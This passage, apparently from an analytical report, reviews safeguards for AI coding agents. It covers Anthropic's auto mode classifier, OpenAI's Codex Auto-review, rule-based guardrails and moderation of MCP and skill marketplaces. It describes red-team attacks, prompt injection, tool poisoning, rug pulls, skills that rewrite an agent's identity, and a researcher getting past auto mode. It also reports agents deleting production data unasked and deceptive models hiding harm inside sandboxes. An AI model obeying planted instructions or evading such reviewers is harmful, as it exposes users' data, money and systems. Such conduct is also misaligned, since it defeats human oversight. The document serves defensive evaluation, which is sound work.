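Whether these miss rates are acceptable depends on how well people do. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for what they knew was a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. At some point in each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. It never ran the command, whatever the tester chose. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode:

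| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode approved | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Auto mode caught 89% of the dangerous commands, and the testers caught 13.6%. The testers blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. This decline is much better evidence of approval fatigue than the 97% acceptance rate, because approving these commands was always a mistake.

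The table also shows that this kind of human review would add little to auto mode. If a person had reviewed every command that the classifier approved, the total caught would have risen only from 937 to 943. The testers caught six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, but they would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, so some commands seem to have been hard for both.

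People probably did worse in this setting than they would at their own jobs. The testers worked in a special environment with nothing of their own to lose, and the company paid them even if they let a command destroy a database. A developer who knows a project might recognise that a command will delete a customer's data. The study also used obviously dangerous commands, so it hardly tested the questions of consent that cause most of auto mode's misses. Anthropic also did not report how many harmless commands the testers and the classifier would have blocked. Still, these weaknesses are unlikely to explain all of the gap between 13.6% and 89%, at least for obvious dangers and people who are clicking through prompts.

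Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to let the company analyse their data. A model scored each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. The agent did serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

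This comparison is based on real work, but it can't show that auto mode caused the difference. Users chose their own mode, and some switch to manual approval for risky jobs. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety software flagged auto mode sessions about 2.6 times as often as manual ones, the rates of serious harm across all sessions would be the same in both modes. Anthropic gives neither the flagging rates nor the number of sessions.

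### Tests by outside companies

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks looking for weaknesses in auto mode. It inserted invented attacks and failures into records of real coding sessions and checked whether the classifier would block them. Apollo gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks with recommendations, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more information about the user's environment. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had not received. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught.

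Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The combined figure includes attacks that Anthropic had studied, so the improvement on the unseen set is better evidence that the changes work generally. Anthropic published these rates, while Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes the methods and lessons. It presents the project as a pilot for testing that Apollo hopes to do for other AI companies. It does not resolve how a monitor can get informed consent from someone whose agent works for hours or days without interruption.

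Anthropic commissioned another company, Trajectory Labs, to test resistance to prompt injection. Trajectory Labs prepared 72 scenarios in which planted instructions were meant to cause serious harm, such as financial fraud or the theft of private data, and ran each ten times. None of the 720 attempts per model succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. The success rate was 5.83% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex with that product's automatic reviewer.

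This result is weaker evidence for auto mode than it appears. With all permission checks switched off, attacks on the Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, or about two attempts in 2,160 if the average covers the same three models. The models resisted nearly every attack on their own, which left auto mode almost nothing to stop. Trajectory Labs also developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. This made the test equally new to every model in it, but a determined attacker would have adjusted the attacks after seeing them fail, and nobody did. The test also ran each scenario ten times, which provides less evidence than trying ten different scenarios. If each scenario is counted once, zero successes in 72 is still compatible with about 4% of new scenarios working.

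Anthropic paid for the study of testers and the Trajectory Labs evaluation, and it published the results in the announcement that made auto mode the default. It had an interest in favorable results, but it also disclosed the 17% miss rate and the limits of several tests, including that OpenAI had updated its reviewer since the comparison. Independent researchers chose cases that were harder for the classifier and found much higher miss rates, partly because their requests left so much unspecified.

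Before the announcement, Cat Wu of Anthropic had told a conference audience that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack" (Willison, 2026, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*). Later in August, Johann Rehberger, who had reported the link leak in ChatGPT, found a way past auto mode (Willison, 2026, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*). Willison, who liked Lockdown Mode for its fixed rules, had argued since the March launch that coding agents should run in a sandbox by default. Anthropic's engineers largely agree. The company acknowledges that any probabilistic defence will miss something, and says it has put most of its engineering effort into limiting what an agent can reach.

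### From an option to the default

Auto mode became available to all Claude Code users on 10 July 2026. On 14 August, Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, unless users or their administrators had already chosen another setting. It also stopped charging those users for the classifier's computation. Enterprise customers and developers who paid through Anthropic's API still had to turn it on themselves.

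That exception no longer applies in newer versions of Claude Code, which start interactive terminal sessions in auto mode on every plan, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), checked against the software on 12 November, lists some cases that still start with manual approval, including automated runs without a user present and a configuration for American health privacy rules.

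On 22 October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week, again on the Pro, Max and Team plans. The company says it used its test results to strengthen auto mode across its products, but the published figures cover only Claude Code. They don't measure how well the classifier handles other kinds of work, where there may be no version history to use to undo an action.

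The new default matters most for people who never change their settings. They now get an automated check that isn't subject to fatigue, and they see fewer of the prompts they mostly accepted. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. An engineer at Gusto switches out of auto mode and checks each tool call by hand when working on live infrastructure. At Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, the manager of the platform engineering team has configured the classifier not to approve emails or chat messages to other people.

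## Review at the sandbox boundary: OpenAI's Codex

Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, runs most commands without asking for approval because a sandbox limits the damage they can do, whereas Claude Code's auto mode uses a classifier to check nearly every shell command. By default, Codex can read files and run programs on the user's computer, but it can edit files only in a chosen folder and can't use the network. When a task requires more than that, the agent has to ask. Since April 2026, users have been able to let a second agent, called Auto-review, answer these requests.

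How often the agent has to ask for approval depends on the sandbox. Wiesen recalls in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that Codex had no sandbox on Windows in September 2025. Users had to approve nearly every command, including read-only ones, or give the agent unrestricted access. A sandbox removes most of these prompts, but people still try to avoid the rest, as Claude Code's users did. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that a sizable minority of Codex users at OpenAI had pre-approved every command beginning with "python", which lets the agent run almost any program outside the sandbox.

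### What the reviewer reads and decides

Auto-review makes only decisions that would otherwise go to a person. According to OpenAI's documentation, *Auto-review*, it reviews commands that need to leave the sandbox, blocked network requests, edits outside the chosen folder, some calls to connected apps, and visits to new websites. Turning the feature on doesn't enlarge the sandbox. The reviewer should deny requests that would send secrets to untrusted places, search for passwords, seriously weaken security, or permanently destroy data. It may approve a risky action if the user explicitly asked for it.

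The reviewer is a Codex agent whose only job is to decide on these requests. Trębacz and colleagues kept it separate from the main agent because OpenAI optimises the main agent to finish the user's task, which creates pressure to treat a permission check as an obstacle. In April the reviewer ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking at a low reasoning setting. More powerful models were better at recognising risk and working out what the user wanted in OpenAI's tests.

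Anthropic withholds tool results and the agent's prose from its classifier, whereas OpenAI gives its reviewer a condensed record that includes both and omits only the agent's private reasoning. The reviewer can see, for example, whose job a number refers to, the kind of fact that Yang and colleagues found a classifier needs. But text that an attacker has planted in a file can also reach the reviewer. OpenAI's red-teaming found cases in which Auto-review could be misled into approving commands, though Trębacz and colleagues don't say how.

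When the reviewer denies an action, the main agent receives the reason and is told to find a safer way or ask the user, and not to reach the same result through a workaround. Three denials in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews, end the agent's current turn. The user can approve one retry of the exact action that was denied. The reviewer considers that approval but can deny the action again if the policy doesn't let users overrule that kind of denial.

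### Ten thousand actions

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the design with 10,000 actions from Codex's use inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. The other 720 would each have interrupted a user under manual approval. Auto-review approved 713 of them and denied seven. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. Auto-review therefore cut interruptions from 720 to three, a factor of 240, which is close to the roughly 200 that OpenAI reports. The ratios depend on the work, the environment and the sandbox settings.

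This snapshot measures convenience, not how much harm the reviewer prevented. In a sample of real requests that OpenAI's staff had approved in March 2026, Auto-review approved 99.1%. At that rate it would deny six or seven of 720 harmless requests, so all seven denials in the snapshot could be mistakes. But some of the requests that Auto-review denied in the March sample may have been dangerous, since people in Anthropic's experiment approved 86% of the dangerous commands they were shown.

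### Real requests for one question, synthetic ones for the other

OpenAI measured usability on real traffic and safety mostly on cases it had made for the purpose:

| What OpenAI measured | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Requests approved | Real requests that users had approved | 99.1% |
| Overeager actions denied | Synthetic | 90.3% |
| Prompt injections denied, three categories | Synthetic | 99.3% |
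| Prompt injections denied, all categories | Synthetic | 90.2% |
| Trajectories with at least one denial | Hard version of a test called MonitoringBench | 96.1% |

Real traffic is better than synthetic cases for measuring false alarms, because it contains the odd but harmless requests that developers' agents routinely make. But dangerous requests are so rare in real traffic that it is hard to measure how many are missed. Synthetic cases can supply enough of them, though they may be easier or harder to recognise than real ones.

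Neither kind of data shows what share of the reviewer's denials are correct. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful and Auto-review's false positive rate is 0.9%, the share of approved requests it denied. With a recall of 90.3%, only about 9% of its denials would be correct. That is tolerable here because a wrong denial usually causes little disruption. In more than half of cases, Codex finds an acceptable solution without the user's help.

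The 99.3% recall for prompt injection covers attempts to run an outsider's code, steal secrets or upload data elsewhere, but not destructive deletions or data tampering. OpenAI reports in a footnote that recall falls to 90.2% when those are included, so recall on the added categories alone must be below that. Trębacz and colleagues say the reviewer allowed most of the missed cases because they weren't serious enough, and that researchers often agreed. They may be right, but then some of the test's labels were wrong, and I would trust the correction more if people outside the company had made it.

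The figure for overeager actions isn't directly comparable with the 83% that auto mode's classifier caught in Anthropic's March test. It looks better, but Anthropic's cases came from real work. The MonitoringBench result uses an easier standard, because a trajectory counts as caught if the reviewer would reject any action in it, even a harmless one.

All these recall figures also cover only dangerous requests that reach the reviewer. Tests of the whole product, such as the Trajectory Labs comparison in which 5.83% of attacks on Codex succeeded, can also detect harm from unreviewed actions.

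### Harm inside the sandbox

OpenAI warns that Auto-review does not guarantee security and doesn't expect systems of this kind ever to do so. It also warns that the reviewer can't see what happens inside the sandbox. A model hiding its intentions could do harm there, or write a request that looks innocent. OpenAI recommends other methods for that risk, such as monitoring a model's written reasoning.

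A tool can cause harm inside the sandbox even when the model isn't deceptive. Wu and colleagues tested Caper on tools that secretly damage project files. They note that in Codex's default sandbox, most of the harms in their tests would never reach the reviewer, because the damage happens in a folder the agent is free to edit.

One remedy is to let the agent inspect its own work. Wu and colleagues tested YoloFS, which shows the agent a summary of the files each command changed and lets it undo the changes. The agent did so in 66 of 102 dangerous tasks, but 35.3% of the tasks still ended in harm. The figure was 6.9% in the same Claude Code software with Caper, which has a separate approver judge the changes before they become permanent. The two systems differ in both who judges the changes and when, so the comparison can't show which matters more. It gives some support to OpenAI's choice not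 to leave the decision to the agent doing the work.

*Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the other controls that the company uses internally alongside the reviewer. Staff can't switch the sandbox off. Codex can reach expected network destinations, can't reach certain others, and needs approval for unfamiliar ones. Ordinary security software records that a program started or a file changed, but not why. Codex's logs add the user's request, the approval decisions and the tool results. When the security software raises an alert, another AI agent uses these logs to separate expected behaviour and honest mistakes from cases that need attention, and the security team reviews its analysis. For agents that run persistently, OpenAI also combines the sandbox and Auto-review with monitoring and separate identities for agents.

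Trębacz and colleagues hope that agents will one day deserve the same permissions as employees, and suggested in April that this might happen as soon as late 2026. In November, *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) described how OpenAI still enforces file and network limits on macOS, Linux and Windows.

### Measuring what a check covers

Every check on an agent has a version of this problem, because it can cover only the actions that pass through it. In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) set out to measure how much such checks miss. They identified 15 routes by which an agent's decision can take effect and eight designs for checking them, ranging from no check to one in the kernel, the core of the operating system.

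To test a design, their software replays 15 fixed actions through a real agent program. No language model takes part, so every run is the same. The check records its decisions, while an independent sensor in the kernel records what actually happened on the computer. The software then compares the two records and sorts each action into one of three groups:

- **Checked**: the check made a decision about the action.
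- **Bypassed**: the action took effect without a decision.
- **Prevented**: something outside the check's policy, such as a network filter, blocked the action.

Before the count begins, the software sends an action that the policy must deny, and continues only if the check refuses it and logs the refusal. Without this test, a check that was still starting up would seem to have gaps. The software also accepts a logged denial only if the kernel's record confirms that the action didn't happen.

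Toyoda and colleagues found a trade-off between how many actions a check covers and how much it reveals about each one. A gateway, which sits between the agent and its tools, can read a whole request, but only if the request passes through it. If the bookkeeper's agent pays the plumber through a gateway, the gateway can read the amount and the account number. A kernel check could in principle cover at least 13 of the 15 routes, but it would show only that some program had contacted the bank. It can't link an action to a tool or task, and it also picks up unrelated programs.

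A second check doesn't necessarily cover more actions. When Toyoda and colleagues combined an agent's built-in permission checks with a gateway, the two covered seven of the 15 actions, and the other eight took effect without any decision. The gateway gave more detail about some actions but covered no new ones. ActPlane, a kernel-level product, also covered seven actions, all of them among the eight that the other two had missed. Together, the three would have covered 14 of the 15, though Toyoda and colleagues didn't run that combination.

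The evidence for the rest of the analysis is weaker. The 15 test actions used only four of the 15 routes, so the results for the other 11 come from reasoning about the designs. Coverage also doesn't measure accuracy, so a check that approved everything could score perfectly.

Toyoda and colleagues classified Codex from its documentation and didn't test it. The share of actions that the reviewer checks would be an incomplete measure of Codex's safety, because the sandbox blocks many actions on its own. Most unreviewed actions can do only what the sandbox permits, but commands that a user's or company's own rules allow can run outside it without review. A company can reduce the risk from unreviewed actions by keeping those rules narrow and keeping anything valuable out of the folders that the agent can change.

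### Rules that don't rely on a model's judgement

Codex also applies fixed rules, which settle some requests before they reach the reviewer. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, describes rules that allow a command, forbid it or send it for approval based on its opening words. Whoever writes a rule can include examples of commands it should and shouldn't match, and Codex tests the rule against them when it loads the rules file. OpenAI uses such rules to let its engineers' agents view proposed code changes without needing approval.

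These rules give the same answer every time, but a command's opening words reveal little about its effect. A rule can do more when the agent's tools have narrow purposes. For example, if an airline's agent must not cancel a flight that the customer has already taken, the software can check whether the flight was taken before it cancels. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) call such a check a symbolic guardrail. They examined 126 requirements for an airline agent, an in-car assistant and a medical records assistant, and judged that fixed rules could enforce 93 of them (74%). All but five of the 93 needed only simple checks, such as comparing the customer's name with the name on the ticket.

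When the agents had these requirements only in their instructions, they broke at least one enforceable rule in 20% to 78% of runs, depending on the model and the test. The 78% figure comes from tests in which the user tried to make the medical assistant break a rule. With the guardrails on, violations fell to zero, but only because the software rejected every call that would have counted as one. The agents also didn't get worse at their work. The in-car assistant's success rate rose from 59% to 72%. The other rates rose too, though several of those gains could be due to chance. A likely reason for the improvement is that the agent could see from the error message which rule it had broken and try something else.

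Writing the rules takes knowledge of the field. Hong and colleagues didn't implement ten of the medical rules because they didn't know things like the proper dosage units for different drugs. Fixed rules also can't enforce a requirement to use a suitable tone, avoid invented facts or apply common sense. They are hardest to write for a general-purpose agent like Codex, because nobody can list in advance everything a user might not want it to do. Trębacz and colleagues choose to give up the certainty of traditional security rules in exchange for a reviewer that can interpret a situation.

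Even a well-chosen rule can fail if the software applies it incorrectly. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, address this by writing policies in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. Their system allows a tool call only under this condition:

allow ⇔ (P₁ ∨ … ∨ Pₖ) ∧ (R₁ ∧ … ∧ Rₘ) ∧ ¬(F₁ ∨ … ∨ Fₙ) ∧ E

The software allows an action only if at least one permit (P) applies, every requirement (R) holds, no prohibition (F) applies, and every relevant check runs without an error (E). For the bookkeeper's agent, a permit might cover payments to suppliers. The requirements might be that the account number is on file and that the bookkeeper has confirmed this exact payment, and a prohibition might protect the payroll account. If the software can't read the supplier's record, it denies the payment. An email claiming that the bookkeeper has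 already agreed makes no difference, because text in tool results never counts as evidence.

Rules can also refer to earlier events, for example by allowing a change only after the agent has looked up the record. Sankar and colleagues proved that, for every possible history, the software's decision matches the formal meaning of the policy.

The system's first test used a customer service benchmark and five open models from Alibaba's Qwen family. Without the system, the agents made at least 33 forbidden calls that changed records, and with it they made none. When each denial included the rule that had failed, agents completed 70.9% of their tasks, compared with 72.7% without the system, a difference that could be due to chance. When denials included no reason, the rate fell to 68.9%, a drop that is unlikely to be due to chance.

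Restricting permissions reduced success on legitimate tasks much more on a second benchmark, which tests resistance to attacks. Sankar and colleagues let the agents read customers' own records and public data but not change anything. The success rate of attacks placed directly in the agent's prompt fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, and that of attacks planted in material it read fell from 22.3% to 3.8%. But success on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%, because most of them required a change. In the telecom tests, where legitimate tasks needed hardly any changes, their success rate stayed at about 75%. A bookkeeper who needs an agent to pay bills would have to grant more permissions and accept less protection than these figures suggest.

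A check on tool calls also can't stop harm in the agent's reply, such as dangerous medical advice. In the customer service and travel tests, attacks of that kind still succeeded in 30.2% of runs, compared with 41% without the system.

The proof can't reveal a mistake in the rules, which a language model helped to draft and people corrected by hand. It also assumes that the software receives accurate records and that every tool call with consequences passes through the check. A measurement like the one Toyoda and colleagues made can test whether a real system meets that last condition.

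## Checking the tools themselves: marketplaces for skills and connectors

A check on tool calls can approve a payment to the right account, but the payment tool may still send the money somewhere else. Agents increasingly use tools written by strangers, which users add from online marketplaces. Marketplace operators must decide which tools to list, much as social networks decide which posts to allow.

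The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in late 2024, is a widely adopted standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. A supplier offers tools through a program called an MCP server, which may run on the user's computer or the supplier's. When an agent's software connects to the server, it receives each tool's name, plain-language description and required inputs. The model reads this information to decide which tool to call and what to send it. Anthropic calls these connections "connectors", and OpenAI distributes them as part of "plugins".

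A skill is a folder built around a text file of instructions, sometimes with scripts and reference material, and it needs no server. Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026) explain in *ClawHub Security Signals* that an agent loads the full instructions into its input if the skill's short description seems useful for the task. Only about 10% of the 67,453 skills they collected came with separate code files, so for most skills a reviewer has mainly prose to judge.

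Tool descriptions need moderating because the agent treats them as guidance. In tool poisoning, a supplier puts harmful instructions in a tool's description. *MCP-SafetyBench* (Zong, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks about holdings in Johnson & Johnson. The tool's description quietly replaces the company's stock symbol with Tesla's, so the agent plans the task correctly but looks up the wrong company. Like instructions planted in a web page, the description comes from a third party, but it is present whenever the tool is available, and the user has chosen to trust its source.

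A supplier can also wait until a marketplace has approved a harmless tool and then change it, which security researchers call a "rug pull". If the tool runs on the supplier's own server, the supplier can change what it does without changing its description.

### The malicious skills on ClawHub

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people connect to their email, messages, calendars and files. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), in early 2026 anyone with an instruction file and an account more than a week old could publish on its marketplace, ClawHub, without proving who they were.

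The security company Koi audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and reported on 1 February 2026 that 341 of them, about 12%, were malicious. Koi attributed 335 of these to one campaign because they used nearly identical tactics. By Koi's count, 111 of the 341 posed as cryptocurrency tools, 57 posed as YouTube utilities and 29 imitated ClawHub's name. Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026) is written in the voice of an OpenClaw agent belonging to the researcher Oren Yomtov, who checked every finding.

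The instructions for these skills looked professional but required the user to first install another program, which was malware. Depending on the computer, it could steal passwords, cryptocurrency wallets, chat sessions and personal files, or record what the user typed. Two of the other skills worked as advertised but also contained hidden code that let the attacker take control of the computer.

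Koi documented working malware and live servers controlled by the attackers, but it did not report how many people had installed the skills or lost anything. Download counts are a poor substitute, because the attackers inflated them to rank their skills above legitimate ones.

Other counts differ a lot. By 16 February Koi had found 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700, a smaller share of a much larger marketplace. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* reports that the security company Antiy had already attributed at least 1,184 to twelve accounts by 5 February, 677 of them to a single account. These figures can't be added or read as a trend, because the marketplace was growing quickly and each company used its own method. Some widely reported numbers also include skills that may not be malicious. TechInformed's *OpenClaw adds VirusTotal scanning for ClawHub skills* reports that Snyk, another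 security company, found 283 skills with critical flaws that exposed passwords or keys, but an author can create such a flaw through carelessness.

Most of the attacks were familiar ones from older software marketplaces. *MalSkillBench* (2026), a test set that includes 703 malicious skills collected from public ClawHub repositories, found that 86.3% of them relied on a fake program that the user or agent had to install first. A few campaigns produced most of the collection. In a less familiar attack, some skills rewrote the agent's description of its own identity and goals. A scanner tuned only to the skills found so far could do well against the next copy of the same campaign but miss this kind of attack.

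### What ClawHub added, and what still got through

On 2 or 3 February, OpenClaw's creator added a way for users to report skills, according to Secure Blink's *OpenClaw marketplace flooded with 341 malicious skills in major supply chain attack*. Later that week, OpenClaw announced that VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, would check every skill published on ClawHub. ClawHub first looks up a hash of the whole skill in VirusTotal's records. If VirusTotal has no earlier analysis, a language model examines the skill's instructions and any scripts. ClawHub then automatically approves harmless skills, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks downloads of malicious ones. It rescans every active skill daily.

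OpenClaw said from the start that this was "not a silver bullet". Antivirus software recognises known malicious files and programs that resemble them, but an ordinary sentence telling an agent to send a file to an outside address matches no virus signature. The user may also want the agent to do this, if the skill's purpose is to back up files to that address. VirusTotal's language model can analyse the instructions, but it still has to classify them as legitimate or not.

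The limits soon became clear. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined ClawHub between February and May and reported five harmful skills that the marketplace had not blocked. Two of them, as Unit 42 describes them, worked through instructions rather than malware:

- A financial adviser told the agent to fetch a list of products from the publisher's website before answering any question about money, and always to use the publisher's referral links. The publisher could change the list at any time after installation.
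- Another skill directed agents to pool their users' cryptocurrency in the operator's wallet before the launch of a new token. The operator could buy the token first at the lowest price and later sell it to outsiders who mistook the agents' activity for real demand.

The other three were malware, which scanning is supposed to catch. One had passed ClawHub's automated audit although it used the same kind of fake installation step as the campaign Koi had exposed in February. Another was built to exploit a limit on what scanners will process. A different security company had disclosed that skill in March, yet people could still download it in mid-May. After Unit 42 reported all five, OpenClaw deleted them and banned the publishers' accounts. (Palo Alto Networks sells protection against such skills, including a product from Koi, so both companies profit from concern about them.)

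ClawHub now combines several kinds of check. Koc and colleagues, who work at the OpenClaw Foundation and the chipmaker NVIDIA, compared three of them on the latest versions of the skills that were public on 31 May. VirusTotal looked for malware, a second program searched for risky patterns in code and text, and NVIDIA's SkillSpector used a language model to judge what the instructions and requested permissions would let an agent do. Of the 35,600 skills flagged by at least one scanner, 82% were flagged by just one, and only 468 were flagged by all three.

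ClawScan, the marketplace's own system, then used a language model to combine this evidence with facts about the publisher and the skill's history:

| ClawScan's verdict | Skills | Flagged by VirusTotal | Flagged by pattern search | Flagged by SkillSpector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41,743 | 4.4% | 3.2% | 32.7% |
| Suspicious | 25,504 | 12.7% | 12.0% | 75.3% |
| Malicious | 206 | 72.8% | 12.6% | 6.8% |

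None of the scanners could safely be used alone to decide which skills to block. Blocking everything that SkillSpector flagged would remove almost half the marketplace but miss 192 of the 206 skills that ClawScan classified as malicious. Blocking everything that VirusTotal flagged would catch 150 of those 206, but also block 5,075 skills that ClawScan rated clean or suspicious.

The table does not show which scanner was right, because people had not checked most of ClawScan's verdicts, and ClawScan received the scanners' results before reaching them. Its "malicious" label also covers more than malware. ClawScan applied it to a skill that openly promoted ways to get past websites' bot detection, which a user might well want. The figure of 206 is therefore not a count of malware and is not comparable with Koi's February figure.

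SkillSpector's flags are meant to warn that a skill is powerful, not to accuse it of being malicious. A skill that copies meeting notes to a user's computer got the highest risk score, but ClawScan judged it clean because it was open about what it did. A television controller from a known OpenClaw maintainer was rated suspicious because it also accepted commands through channels it did not properly disclose. ClawHub's auditors therefore check whether a skill's name, stated purpose, permissions and contents are consistent, according to OpenClaw's *Security Audits*. The marketplace shows how powerful a skill is separately from its advice on whether to install it. Checking for consistency is better than asking whether a skill can reach sensitive data, since most useful skills can. It would not stop a publisher who openly states a harmful purpose and persuades users to accept it.

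### Whether the agent notices a poisoned tool

A marketplace could leave more of the checking to agents if models reliably spotted harmful tools. Zong and colleagues tested this with 245 cases built on real MCP servers. Each case paired one of 20 types of attack with an ordinary task in financial analysis, navigation, code repositories, web search or browser control. About three quarters of the attacks came from the server, through a false description, a changed tool or misleading results. The rest came from the user or the software running the agent. One program checked whether the agent had completed the task, and another checked whether the attack had succeeded.

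The team ran each case three times on each of 13 models, all but one from 2025. Attack success rates ranged from 29.8% against Qwen3-235B to 48.2% against OpenAI's o4-mini. Poisoned descriptions meant to redirect the agent to a different tool worked 70.6% of the time, while other kinds worked 19.1% of the time on average.

The overall rates somewhat overstate the danger tool suppliers posed in the test, because they include attacks on the software running the agent. Those attacks succeeded 82% of the time, but a supplier who only publishes a tool doesn't normally control that software. The models are also old by now, and the test left out the guards and approval systems that companies put around their agents.

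More attacks succeeded against models that completed more tasks. Zong and colleagues suggest that models trained to follow tool instructions precisely also follow harmful ones. Another possible reason is that a weak agent often fails before it reaches the step the attacker needs. No model completed more than about 21% of the tasks under attack, so many runs could have failed that early.

Adding a safety warning to the user's request barely reduced the attack success rate, which fell from 39.9% to 38.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. The warning reduced success by about 21 percentage points for attacks that tried to run harmful code or steal credentials, but the rate rose by 9 points for malicious tools with names similar to trusted ones. A warning may help a model detect a dangerous command, but it gives the model no obvious way to determine which of two similarly named suppliers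 is genuine, which a marketplace can check before listing either.

### What the directories review

Directories differ widely in how much they check. The official MCP Registry is deliberately permissive, and under its policy users should "assume minimal-to-no moderation". It records where to find servers and relies on others, including the package registries npm and PyPI, to examine the code. OpenAI and Anthropic review what they list for their own users, following OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements* and Anthropic's directory policy. ClawHub's *Moderation and Account Safety* describes its current system of reports and penalties.

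| Directory | Before or at listing | After an update | When a problem comes to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub | Automated audit of instructions, permissions and files | Audit of each new version, plus repeated malware scans | Staff can hide a listing or ban its publisher, who can appeal |
| MCP Registry | Proof that the publisher controls the name, but no code scan | Publisher must submit a new version to change the listing | Maintainers remove malware, spam, illegal content and broken servers; publishers can appeal |
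| OpenAI | Identity check, scan of the tools and tests on a demo account | Automated checks of new and changed tool definitions | OpenAI investigates user reports and can remove a plugin; developers can appeal |
| Anthropic | Automated scan and a test account, with extra verification for some connectors | Continuing reviews | Anthropic can require fixes as a condition of staying listed |

Both companies treat descriptions as content to moderate. Anthropic requires them to match exactly what a tool does and bans hidden or encoded instructions. It also bans skills and servers that direct Claude to fetch instructions from elsewhere, since the supplier could change those instructions after the review. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* prohibit text that seeks secrets, overrides safeguards or pushes the model to choose one plugin over another. The last rule addresses a new kind of advertising that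 targets the model choosing a tool rather than the user.

OpenAI has the most detailed defence against changes after approval. Its software stores each tool's approved description and inputs and regularly compares them with what the server offers. A new tool stays unavailable until it passes automated checks. If a supplier rewrites a tool's description, users keep the old one until the new one passes the checks.

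But OpenAI stores the tool's description, not the program behind it. A supplier can change a remote server's code without a new submission, as long as the tool appears to work the same way. An invoice tool could pass review and later start sending copies of every invoice to someone else. OpenAI's rules forbid this, but comparing descriptions wouldn't reveal it. Anthropic warns users that a connector's developer can change its tools at any time and that Anthropic doesn't run the servers. The MCP Registry doesn't let anyone alter a published version's listing, but the remote server the listing points to can still change.

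Older marketplaces have the same weakness. Koc and colleagues cite a study of more than 90,000 skills for Amazon's Alexa, which found that vetting was weak and that developers could change the software behind a skill after approval. They also cite research on PyPI in which malicious packages remained available from copies of the registry after they were discovered. The MCP Registry faces a similar problem because other directories copy its data. When it marks a removed server as deleted, each directory then has to act on the change.

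Some of the riskiest tools don't go through marketplace review. Anthropic normally excludes software that transfers money, and OpenAI's guidelines prohibit plugins that do so. The bookkeeper in the earlier example could therefore find a reviewed tool for reading invoices but probably not one for paying them. Both companies also let customers connect servers privately, outside the public directory, but an office that connects its own payment server has to vet that server itself.

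### What review costs a small developer

ClawHub required very little from publishers, which helped attackers. Identity checks would have made it harder for twelve accounts to publish over a thousand harmful skills and for a banned publisher to return. Such checks also burden honest people who write small tools in their spare time.

OpenAI asks developers for a verified identity, a privacy policy, customer support details, test cases and a demo account with sample data. It doesn't estimate how long a review will take, and developers can't pay for or request a faster one. Projects that keep their data in the EU can't submit an MCP server, so their developers first have to create a project elsewhere. A large company can assign staff to this work, but someone working alone may give up or distribute the tool without review.

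A small mistake can mean another wait. In *Clarification needed on rejection feedback*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer reports being rejected because some tool labels seemed wrong and the developer's name did not match the verified one. In another forum discussion, *Understanding the rejecting conditions on a ChatGPT App*, a developer complains of being unable to find the verified name and having to wait again after resubmitting. These posts don't show how common the problem is. OpenAI has since stopped requiring a written justification for each label.

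The labels matter for safety because they record whether a tool can change data, do something irreversible or reach the public internet. An agent's software can use them to decide when to ask for confirmation. A reviewer who accepted a false "read-only" label to save a developer time would weaken that protection for everyone who installed the tool.

Anthropic reduces the burden by charging no fee and requiring no negotiated contract. According to its *Partnership FAQ*, everyone goes through the same review process, with no faster track. Anthropic says it gives a checkmark to connectors it has verified and labels those that have passed only its automated checks "Community". A small developer can therefore get listed without the closer review, but users have to understand that "Community" describes how much checking took place and that neither label limits what a connector can do.

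## Harm spread over many requests: the AI-run espionage campaign reported in 2025

Marketplace review can keep harmful tools away from users, but it does not stop people from using legitimate tools to cause harm. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to break into organisations' networks, mostly with open-source programs that security professionals use every day. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic's report, attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002.

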